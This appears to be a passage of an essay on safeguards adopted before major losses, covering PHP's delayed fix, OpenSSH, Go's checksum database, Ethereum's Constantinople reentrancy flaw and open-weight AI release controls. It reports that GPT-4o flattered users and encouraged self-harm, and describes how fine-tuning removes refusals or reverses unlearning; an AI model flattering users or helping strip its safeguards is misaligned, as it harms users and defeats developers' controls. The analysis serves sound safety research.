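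Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. In October, Anthropic introduced a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that request them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as suitable for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This condition is sensible, but it means the projects with the fewest maintainers can make the least use of the service.

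### PHP's two-year delay

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had an audit and some paid staff before its emergency in October 2026, which the PHP Foundation describes in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years, carried out by the firm Quarkslab. While fixing one of the flaws Quarkslab had reported, a developer working for the foundation noticed signs of another.

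PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave data half-prepared and later treat it as valid. Developers suspected that an attacker might exploit this but could not find a way to do it themselves. They drafted several repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many extensions. The security team worked by consensus and feared choosing the wrong repair, so the work stalled for months. The foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

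On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying flaw in PHP. Calif had shown that an attacker could use it to take over a server without logging in. The foundation then put several people on the problem full time, and PHP released a fix 71 days later, on 21 October, along with one for a related flaw. It had planned to wait another day, but news of the flaws had leaked. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake.

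Attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Two groups of defenders had found the same problem on the same day, so someone else could plausibly have found it too.

Faster discovery of flaws may soon leave maintainers less time to fix them. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). PHP needed more than twice that long with several people working full time, and many projects have no one working full time.

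PHP mostly lost the two-year head start the audit gave it because nobody had both the time and the authority to settle on a fix. Sorting reports takes up much of the time that funding pays for. Daubois (2026) reports in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

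### What a narrow escape changes

It is unclear whether PHP escaped mass hacking. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". Three weeks later, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the same flaws "widely exploited". By then PHP had also patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

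Heartbleed is evidence that people will pay before they know of a large loss. Companies pledged money 17 days after the bug was disclosed. Four months later, an American hospital chain announced the theft of 4.5 million patients' data, and a security firm traced the theft to Heartbleed. The xz back door was potentially as serious but brought in much less new money.

One explanation is that funding programmes already existed by 2024. Another is that Heartbleed was expensive even for organizations that no one had attacked, because they had to update their servers and replace encryption keys. Most xz users never installed the dangerous version, so they had nothing to repair. If companies pay because of repair costs, PHP should attract more support than xz did, since website operators worldwide had to update quickly.

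Several of PHP's improvements came before the emergency, so they were not a response to it. In May 2026 The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a new security team, with a grant from Alpha-Omega for one full-time post. It cited the growing number of flaws and poor-quality reports that AI tools were producing. The post was for six months, so if it began when the foundation announced it, the money was due to run out about four weeks after the emergency. The security team has also begun to decide by majority, which costs no money and corrects one cause of the delay.

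The foundation would need new money to hire more staff. Its director, Elizabeth Barron, is its only full-time employee and works with 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. EconoTimes' *PHP Proposals Nearly Double as Contributor Growth Falls Behind* (2026) reports that proposed changes to PHP have almost doubled in a year without a similar rise in contributors.

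Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* shows about 800 small backers, whose donations start at $5 a month. If all of them still gave that minimum, they would provide $48,000 a year, less than half the $100,000 a year that the foundation charges for a top-level company membership. Its company memberships start at $12,000 a year. Companies that join because of the October emergency will decide whether to renew in late 2027. If they behave like the homeowners in Gallagher's flood study, some will have lost interest by then.

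## Safeguards adopted before a major loss

PHP's developers suspected a serious flaw for two years before they fixed it. Other developers have removed dangers before anyone exploited them, and their decisions are the best evidence against the claim that permissionless communities act only after a large loss. A clear success should pass four tests:

- **No earlier loss:** The community had not already suffered a major loss of the kind the safeguard addresses.
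- **Wide adoption:** Many of the people at risk came to use it.
- **Survival:** It stayed in place for years.
- **Evidence:** There is some sign that it worked.

The evidence test is the hardest to pass because a safeguard that prevents every loss leaves no losses to count. An attack on a similar system without the safeguard can provide evidence instead.

### Quantum-resistant key exchange in OpenSSH

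OpenSSH is a free program for logging in to other computers over an encrypted connection. Each session starts with a key exchange, a calculation that gives both computers the same secret key without sending it. Traditional key exchange methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a powerful enough quantum computer could.

OpenSSH made a quantum-resistant key exchange the default in version 9.0, released in April 2022, although nobody has built a quantum computer that can break conventional key exchange. OpenSSH cites estimates that such a computer is 5 to 20 years away. OpenSSH (2022) explained that an attacker can record an encrypted session today and decrypt it once the computer exists, so anything that must stay secret for decades is already at risk.

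The new method is a hybrid in which the two computers run both the previous default, X25519, and a newer method called NTRU Prime, then combine the results into one key. An attacker has to break both to read the session. This was a sensible precaution, because new methods can fail. Three months after the release, two researchers broke SIKE, another candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

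OpenSSH's small development team made the decision itself. It had offered a quantum-resistant method as an experiment since 2019 and did not wait for the US standards agency NIST, which published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. In April 2025 the team changed the default again, to a hybrid that uses one of those standards. *Post-Quantum/Traditional Hybrid Key Exchange with the Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism* (Kampanakis, Stebila and Hansen, 2026), the internet specification for that hybrid, came out 16 months later.

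Users only had to install a new version on both computers. If one computer still ran an older version, the two fell back to a method they shared, so the change did not stop anyone from connecting. Since version 10.1, OpenSSH has warned users when a connection falls back this way.

Estimates of adoption differ widely. *Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure* (Haque, Vinberg and colleagues, 2026) found support for post-quantum cryptography on 45% of the 1.52 million servers scanned in February 2026. The security company Forescout counted over 160 million servers in May and reported 11.8%. Forescout added up its counts for each method, so it probably counted some servers more than once, and the true share could be as low as 8.5%. It also reports support on about 40% of servers that run OpenSSH. That is a fairer measure of what the OpenSSH team achieved,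 since the team cannot update other people's programs.

The default seems to explain most of this adoption. Of the supporting servers that Haque and colleagues found, 99% offered the method that OpenSSH enabled by default in 2022. An organization's revenue and number of employees made little difference, as expected if most administrators just installed an update. Adoption is lower on devices that rarely receive updates. In company networks, Forescout found suitable versions of OpenSSH on half of ordinary IT devices but only 6% of connected medical devices.

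Web servers have been slower to adopt quantum-resistant key exchange. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (2026) reports it on 9.1% of them. Yet Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said in October 2025 that the technique protected more than half of the human traffic it handled, up from about 2% of connections in March 2024. Cloudflare and a few browser makers could switch it on for a large share of users without waiting for each website's owner to act.

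OpenSSH's safeguard against quantum attack passes the tests for no earlier loss and survival, and its adoption is substantial but incomplete. It cannot pass the evidence test yet, because no one can attack even the old method with a quantum computer. The safeguard adds almost no ongoing burden, so by the formula for when a control is worthwhile, it is justified even if a useful quantum computer is unlikely. OpenSSH's developers argue that if such machines never arrive, users will only have moved to methods with stronger mathematical foundations.

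OpenSSH's safeguard is the closest of these cases to prevention without precedent, because its developers did not cite a past loss. The general danger that recorded messages could be read later was already known. American codebreakers in the Venona project read Soviet messages years after recording them, although they did so by exploiting a mistake in how the Soviets had used their codes.

### Go's checksum database

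Programmers in Go, a language developed at Google, download shared code in units called modules. Authors do not upload modules to a central registry, so Go's tools can fetch them directly from sites such as GitHub. A module's author, or anyone who controlled the site hosting it, could once have replaced the code of an existing version without users noticing.

Go's first protection was a file that recorded a checksum, a short fingerprint of a module's code, when a programmer first downloaded it. Any later change would produce a different checksum. But the first download had no protection, because there was nothing to compare it with. Two Go developers, Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, suggested a public database of checksums for everyone:

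1. When someone first requests a new module version, the database fetches the code and records its checksum.
2. Every programmer who later adds that version checks the download against the same entry.
3. If the two differ, the installation fails.

This gives attackers a reason to target the database itself. Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organizations run separate servers and accepting whatever a majority confirmed, as a bridge can require several verifiers. They rejected the idea because it would cost more and because an attacker who compromised a majority would leave no trace.

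They chose a transparency log instead, a list that the operator can add to but cannot secretly remove entries from. Each programmer's computer stores a signed fingerprint of the whole log and accepts a newer log only with proof that it still contains the old one. If Google showed someone a false log, it would have to keep showing that person the false version indefinitely, and comparing it with anyone else's copy would expose the deception.

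Russ Cox turned on the Go checksum database by default in Go's development version on 23 May 2019, warning colleagues to expect undiscovered problems. It reached ordinary users with Go 1.13 later that year, as *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched* (Hockman, 2019) announced. Most users had to do nothing, but companies with private code had to list it in a setting. Otherwise, their installations would fail and might send the names of secret projects to Google. The tool was designed to fail if it got no answer from the database, because otherwise an attacker could have defeated the check by blocking the database.

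The proposal doesn't mention any earlier attack on Go users, though there had been a near miss in 2018, when a stranger registered the abandoned GitHub username behind a popular Go package and restored the code, apparently with good intentions. The main lesson came from a loss outside Go. The design copies Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, which Google engineers developed after attackers broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011 and issued false certificates for Google's sites.

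Google (2023) illustrated the value of Go's design with a December 2022 attack on users of a test version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Go's design was chosen in 2019, so the attack cannot have influenced it.

There is evidence that the check works. Programmers interviewed for *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) described checksum failures after authors changed releases they had already published. The check can catch such changes whether or not they are malicious. Since 2020, an outside auditor, Source Spotter, has watched for versions with more than one checksum. In *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), its operator also describes rebuilding 2,672 copies of Go's own tools from source and matching every one to the log.

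The best substitute for a controlled test of Go's checksum database is an attack on a system without one. In March 2025 attackers changed the version labels of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 GitHub projects used in automated workflows. The labels then pointed to code that exposed secrets. If someone had done the same to a Go module, downloads of any version already in the database would have failed.

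### The malicious package that Go did not stop

Go's checksum database guarantees that everyone receives the same code, but that code may still be malicious. In November 2021 an attacker published boltdb-go/bolt, named to resemble the popular database module boltdb/bolt, with a back door that let the attacker run commands on a victim's computer. Go's module mirror, a companion service that stores copies of modules, saved the malicious version. The attacker then changed the label on GitHub to point to harmless code, so anyone who inspected the project there saw nothing wrong while Go's tools continued to install the back door.

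Boychenko (2025), in *Go Supply Chain Attack*, reported the package more than three years later and described the attack as an abuse of the mirror's permanent storage. Valsorda, in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, considers it an ordinary use of a deceptive name, made harder to spot because GitHub's website does not check whether the code it displays matches the version that Go installs. Valsorda's account explains the attack better, since a programmer who typed the wrong name would have installed the back door even without a mirror. But the mirror did preserve the malicious version after the attacker removed it from view.

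Permanent storage also makes cleaning up harder. Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, found 2,289 malicious module versions from a 2025 campaign. Of the 390 they had located on both GitHub and the mirror, 74 had disappeared from GitHub by June, but the mirror still supplied all 74 in July. Their larger figure, that at least 99.4% remained available, is weaker evidence because they checked the mirror before they checked whether GitHub had removed the code. After their report, Go's team dealt with 1,377 versions, so the mirror's operator can act when someone identifies a malicious module.

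Go's designers had in mind the danger that someone would change code programmers had already examined. Go passes all four tests for that danger, but it never protected against deceptive names.

### The postponement of Constantinople

Constantinople, an upgrade to Ethereum's rules, was due on 16 January 2019. One part of it, EIP-1283, lowered the fees for some changes to stored data. A day before the upgrade was due, the auditing firm ChainSecurity reported that the lower fees could let thieves exploit previously safe contracts.

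Ethereum charges for each step of a program in units called gas. Many contracts pay people with functions that give the recipient's code only 2,300 gas. Changing stored data required at least 5,000 gas, so the recipient could not do what The DAO's thief had done and alter a balance during a payment. The Constantinople upgrade would have reduced the minimum to 200 gas for data that had already changed in the same transaction.

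ChainSecurity's *Constantinople enables new Reentrancy Attack* (2019) includes a working example, a contract that divides a deposit between two people. Suppose an attacker controls both accounts and deposits $100:

1. The attacker sets the division so that the first account receives 100%. Changing this number again in the same transaction is now cheap.
2. The contract pays the first account $100. That account's code uses the payment's small gas allowance to change its share to zero.
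3. The contract looks up the number again to calculate what it owes the second account, and pays it $100 too.

The attacker leaves with $200, half of it other people's money, and can repeat the process.

ChainSecurity reported the problem at 3:09 a.m. Pacific time through the Ethereum Foundation's bug bounty. Ethereum's main developers began discussing it at 8:52 and decided to postpone Constantinople at 12:08, according to the timeline in MyCrypto's *Ethereum Constantinople Postponed Out of an Abundance of Caution* (2019). Developers, security researchers and companies reached a rough agreement in chat rooms and on a conference call, without a formal vote.

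Anyone who ran Ethereum's software had about 32 hours to install a new version, go back to an older one or change a setting. Ordinary users did not have to do anything. The organizers could contact about 75% of miners and exchanges directly. Postponing the upgrade risked splitting the network, because computers whose operators missed the message would have followed the new rules.

The developers did not know whether any real contract was in danger. An early search had found none, but there was not enough time for a complete search before the upgrade. In *Core devs discussion about a vulnerability in Constantinople, delay of the upgrade*, one participant opposed the postponement, mostly out of irritation with programmers who relied on gas limits for security. Others replied that tutorials had taught programmers to do this.

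Postponing the Constantinople upgrade may have prevented little harm. ChainSecurity's *Constantinople Security Update* describes a later search in which researchers checked several hundred suspicious contracts by hand and confirmed that outsiders could exploit one, which was deployed at four addresses. The search was incomplete, so it does not show that the upgrade would have done little harm. Still, the postponement is better evidence that the community could act on a warning than that doing so prevented a disaster.

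Constantinople took effect on 28 February without the discount. A later upgrade restored the discount and added a rule, described by ChainSecurity, that blocks changes to stored data when 2,300 gas or less remains. A participant in the January call had proposed almost the same rule.

This protection has since weakened. ChainSecurity's *TSTORE Low Gas Reentrancy* (2023) warned that a new kind of temporary storage, which Ethereum added in March 2024, would not follow this rule. Existing contracts stayed safe, but programmers could no longer assume that a small gas allowance would protect new ones.

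The postponement of Ethereum's Constantinople upgrade does not count as a safeguard adopted before a major loss, because it prevented a repeat of an old kind of loss. The DAO had already taught the community how dangerous reentrant calls (repeated calls into a contract before the first has finished) could be. Constantinople differed in that an upgrade could bring the danger back in existing contracts.

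### MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown

MakerDAO launched its dollar-pegged token, Dai, in December 2017 with a way to shut down the whole system. A shutdown fixes the price of the collateral and lets Dai holders exchange their tokens for a share of it. Borrowers can take back any collateral not needed to cover their debt.

A new version of Dai in November 2019 let a minority of token holders start an emergency shutdown by depositing MKR, MakerDAO's voting token, into a contract called the Emergency Shutdown Module. Once deposits reached a threshold, initially 50,000 MKR, anyone could trigger the shutdown. Depositors could not withdraw their MKR, so they had reason not to act lightly. *Emergency Shutdown*, documentation from MakerDAO's successor, Sky, lists stopping a critical bug and resisting malicious decisions by a majority of voters among the shutdown's purposes.

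MakerDAO's founders adopted an emergency shutdown mechanism before the project had lost anything. They may have learned from The DAO, whose investors had no way to shut it down, but the timing alone does not show this. Dai's users received this protection with the token, without having to take any action.

MakerDAO's shutdown process worked at least once. Its *Governance Polls* describes a vote to close a system at a chosen time, and MakerDAO retired its original version of Dai this way in May 2020. That closure was planned and approved by a majority, so it did not test whether a minority could stop an attack. MakerDAO did not use the emergency trigger when its auctions failed in March 2020.

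In March 2023, developers found that an emergency shutdown would not have removed voters' authority over three contracts, according to MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023). A malicious majority of voters might therefore have kept some of its power even after a minority had triggered the shutdown.

MakerDAO's *MKR-to-SKY Upgrade Phase One, Adding Protego To the Chainlog, Spark Proxy Spell* (2025) lists disabling the module among many changes in a single vote on replacing MKR with a new token, SKY. Besides the fear of malicious use, the switch to SKY may have been a reason for disabling the module, since it accepted only MKR. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit* confirms that the upgrade disabled the module and states that the auditors did not assess the economic consequences.

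The module therefore counts as a safeguard adopted before a major loss, but not as one that survived, and nobody knows whether it would have worked in an emergency. MakerDAO may have been right to remove it. For more than five years, the module exposed Dai's users to the risk that a wealthy attacker would shut down the system, and it prevented no loss that anyone can identify.

### Signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum

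Future quantum computers are a threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum as well as OpenSSH, but the main danger for the two blockchains is theft. A digital signature proves that the owner of an account approved a payment. With a powerful enough quantum computer, a thief could calculate an account's private key from its public key and sign as the owner. Roughly a quarter of all bitcoin is at addresses whose public keys are already visible on the ledger, so a thief could prepare a list of targets now.

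In late 2026, ordinary payments on Bitcoin and Ethereum still rely on signatures that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. BIP-360, a draft added to Bitcoin's official collection of proposals in February 2026, describes a new type of address that would keep public keys hidden until the owner spends the coins. It would make quantum-resistant signatures easier to add but would not introduce them. The Ethereum Foundation formed a team in January 2026 to work on quantum resistance across the network.

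According to OpenSSH, many experts expect a quantum computer capable of breaking current cryptography in the mid-2030s, but Google has set itself a 2029 deadline for moving to quantum-resistant methods. The cryptographer Valsorda thinks the risk of such a computer within the next few years is already high enough to justify acting.

OpenSSH has made only its key exchange quantum-resistant by default, so comparing it with the blockchains makes their progress look slower than it is. SSH also uses signatures, and *A Drop-in KEM Replacement for Client Signatures in Post-Quantum SSH* (2026) cites specifications for quantum-resistant ones that were still drafts that April. OpenSSH's developers consider these signatures less urgent because an attacker cannot use a future quantum computer to log in to a session that has already ended. An attacker with such a computer could, however, still steal coins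 left at an old blockchain address.

Changing signatures is also technically harder on a blockchain than in SSH. Two computers that use SSH can agree on any method they both support, but every computer that checks a blockchain's transactions must accept the new signature, or the network may split. Quantum-resistant signatures are also large. One of NIST's standards, at its smallest setting, needs 3,732 bytes for a signature and public key, compared with 96 bytes for a common type of Bitcoin payment. Everyone who keeps a full copy of the ledger has to store the extra data permanently.

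Even after the rules change, each owner has to move their own coins. In *Downtime Required for Bitcoin Quantum-Safety* (2024), Jamie Pont and colleagues calculated that moving them all would take at least 76 days if Bitcoin processed nothing else. It would take about ten months if only a quarter of Bitcoin's capacity were available.

Some owners have died or lost their keys and can never move their coins. In July 2025 the Bitcoin developer Jameson Lopp and several co-authors proposed blocking transfers to the old address types three years after the new addresses became available, and rejecting old signatures two years after that. Coins still protected only by those signatures would then be frozen, unless developers found a safe way for owners to prove their claims.

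Supporters of a deadline argue that without one, thieves with quantum computers would take the coins and depress the price for everyone. Opponents regard freezing someone's money as confiscation, even if the purpose is to protect it. A similar dispute divided Ethereum's users over whether to return the money stolen from The DAO, but Bitcoin's users have to settle theirs before a theft.

### Who could act, and at what cost

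The decisions that came early can be compared with warnings that did not lead to action in time.

| Safeguard | Who could introduce it | What others had to do | Had anyone shown a working attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH's key exchange | Its developers | Install an update | No | Default since 2022 |
| Go's checksum database | Go's team at Google | Usually nothing | Not on Go users | Default since 2019 |
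| Delay of Constantinople | Core developers, with node operators' cooperation | Update software, if they ran a node | Yes | Postponed the same day |
| MakerDAO's shutdown | Its developers | Nothing | No | Present from launch, disabled in 2025 |
| Blocking npm's installation scripts | npm | Approve or replace the scripts they needed | Yes | Declined in 2016, adopted after a worm |
| Repair of PHP's memory flaw | PHP's security team | Possibly change older programs or extensions | Not until August 2026 | Delayed for two years |
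| More verifiers for KelpDAO | KelpDAO | Nothing, for depositors | No | Not in place before the theft |
| New signatures for Bitcoin | No single group | Move their coins | No | Unfinished |

A demonstrated attack was neither necessary nor sufficient for a project to adopt safeguards. OpenSSH and Go acted without one, while npm declined to change its default despite a working demonstration of a worm. A demonstration seems to help most when people doubt that a problem is real. PHP's flaw, for example, received full-time attention only after outsiders had shown that an attack was possible.

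Control by a small group helps because a few people can decide quickly for everyone who accepts the default, but it does not guarantee that they will adopt safeguards before a major loss. npm controlled its own default, and KelpDAO could have added a verifier regardless of LayerZero's advice. The DAO's developers had a warning but could not easily change a contract that was already running.

The clearest difference between the safeguards adopted early and those that were not is how much they disrupted existing use. OpenSSH and Go added protection while leaving nearly everything else as it was, and postponing Constantinople kept the old rules for another six weeks. Blocking npm's scripts would have broken software that people were using, as would some of the possible repairs to PHP. This evidence suggests that Bitcoin's change of signatures will be slow even though the warning is widely known,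 because no small group can impose it and owners would have to spend time and money and might lose their coins.

Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. Early successes are also harder to find than failures. Others exist, such as safetensors, a file format that keeps AI model files from running hidden code. Even the written record of Constantinople has gaps. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.constantinople*, a specification of the upgrade, omits what it calls "the whole awkward situation" because the discount never took effect on the main network.

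Studying only communities that suffered major losses can greatly understate how often safeguards are adopted early. Suppose 20 communities face the same kind of danger. Ten adopt a safeguard early and never suffer a loss. Of the other ten, five adopt it after a loss, and five avoid a loss by luck and never adopt it. Someone who searches for major losses will find only the five that adopted the safeguard after a loss and miss the ten that adopted it early.

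## What developers of open-weight AI models can do before release

OpenSSH's developers could protect people by releasing an update, because most users had no reason to keep the old version. A developer who publishes a model's weights can also release a safer version later, but anyone who wants to misuse the model can keep the copy they already have. Developers therefore have to take most of their precautions against misuse before release.

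### What a download changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not take those copies back.

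A developer that hosts a model can also watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. The page cannot include versions that people keep private.

Several controls from DeFi and open-source software have a counterpart while the developer hosts the model, but few still work after a download.

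| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once people have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause | The developer can suspend the service or one account | None for downloaded copies |
| Admin key | The developer can change or replace the model | The developer can offer a new version but cannot impose it |
| Outflow limit | The developer can cap each account's requests | None |
| Audit | The developer and outside testers look for dangers | Anyone can test the model, but nobody can repair every copy |
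| Waiting period | Selected testers use the model before others | The waiting period is over |
| Default setting | The model refuses some requests | The refusals last until someone removes them |

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often remove that training, and even harmless customization can accidentally weaken it. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. Refusals still deter casual misuse, since many people never change a model's default behavior.

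### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more lasting approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers wanted the models trained on filtered text to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and they tested for this knowledge with harmless questions about subjects such as virology.

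The filter's first stage searched each document for terms that another AI model had collected from 24,453 specialist biology documents. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. In the second stage, a small classifier could review the rest and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this review and discarded all the documents flagged in the first stage, including many harmless ones. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

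The researchers also had to correct the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous subjects and as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to add the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of specialist text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

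This is less protection than you might expect from the number of steps. One such attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 if each rented for $3 an hour. Good training text is harder to obtain. Another group had spent more than $200,000 producing the specialist documents and test questions. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur but is unlikely to stop a government laboratory with its own experts.

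Filtering also cannot prevent a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A safeguard applied after training made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help.

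*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the training data for gpt-oss. The model still knew about as much biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training had not included this reduction. Casper and colleagues treat this as evidence that filtering can fail. But halving the text on a subject leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove theirs completely, so both results could be right.

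Filtering training data is less promising for preventing hacking, because a model that can find and fix flaws in code has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to later training. Filtering the base model's data again would not have addressed the skills added later.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

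Other researchers try to make a finished model hard to modify. Some use "unlearning", further training intended to erase particular knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), people can reverse current versions with fewer than 100 training examples. The knowledge seems to remain in the model after unlearning.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with two methods of this type. Both did about as well as filtering until someone retrained the model, then failed quickly, even when the new training text had nothing to do with biology. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard without knowing it.

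The same researchers also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that wrong knowledge would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes difficult. A newer idea is to train a dangerous ability into a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the published version. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

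### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

If attackers can modify a model, testing it only as released will understate the danger. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore made a version that an attacker might want. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

They trained one version to comply with dangerous requests and to answer biology questions using a web browser. They trained another on 264 practice hacking challenges. They kept the modified models private and published only a general account of the method.

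The team tested whether either version reached the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below that level.

| Test | Result for the modified model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test and worse on the other three |
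| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal to o3 on average, and 3–5 points above the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better than before the extra training, but below o3 |
| Simulated attacks on a computer network | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field.

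OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, so the client set the scope, as in many smart-contract audits. An appendix to the model card lists both the recommendations OpenAI adopted and those it did not, which is more candid than publishing only a favourable conclusion.

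The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training. But the tests may understate what people can do with gpt-oss later. The hacking version often failed because it managed its time badly or used its tools wrongly, and better supporting software could correct some of those faults. OpenAI also measured the danger with mid-2025 methods, and the weights will remain available as methods improve.

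Thinking Machines used a similar procedure for its model Inkling in July 2026. It tested versions trained to comply with harmful requests and gave four outside organizations early access to the model. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its account describes the tests but gives no scores. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he expected from an American AI company. Outsiders can repeat the tests now that they have the weights, but a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

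### When a model adds little

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would happen without it. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one does little to stop them, but it deprives other people of a model they can run privately, adapt to a neglected language or study in detail. Examining open weights helped researchers learn how shallow refusal training is.

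On this view, lighter controls are appropriate for a model well below the frontier. Extensive testing is expensive, and a small laboratory that had to pay for OpenAI's procedure might not release its model, even if it could do no new harm.

The argument is sound for one release but can fail for a series. Under a hypothetical rule, developers could release any model that scores no more than three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. Ten releases that each gained three points would raise the best open model's score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the total risk as well. A fixed limit would do that, because a developer could not justify crossing it by pointing to a competitor's latest model.

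A rule based only on marginal risk also lets the least careful developer set the standard, since everyone else can then publish something equally dangerous. Two models with the same score may not be equally easy to misuse. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, so many more people could run a much smaller model with the same abilities. Thinking Machines took this into account by asking whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, even if it did not extend them.

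### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai explained in the model card that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The size of the change depends on the skill measured.

| Z.ai's test results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
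| Developing attacks on real flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Attacks completed within two hours, out of 869 tasks (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 |

The second and third tests show a much larger gain than the first in the skill that an attacker needs most. Judged by the first test alone, GLM-5.3 could seem to add little to a model that anyone could already download.

Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. KrASIA reports that the company initially limited the most sensitive functions to these partners and to verified users. Z.ai then widened access through its own service before releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to stay registered while using the companies' strongest hacking models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model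 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai had already offered a hosted version first with GLM-5.2, which Dataconomy reports reached paying subscribers on 13 June, before the company published the weights. A company can choose that order for commercial reasons alone. In August, Z.ai also gave a safety reason, used vetted testers and restricted particular functions.

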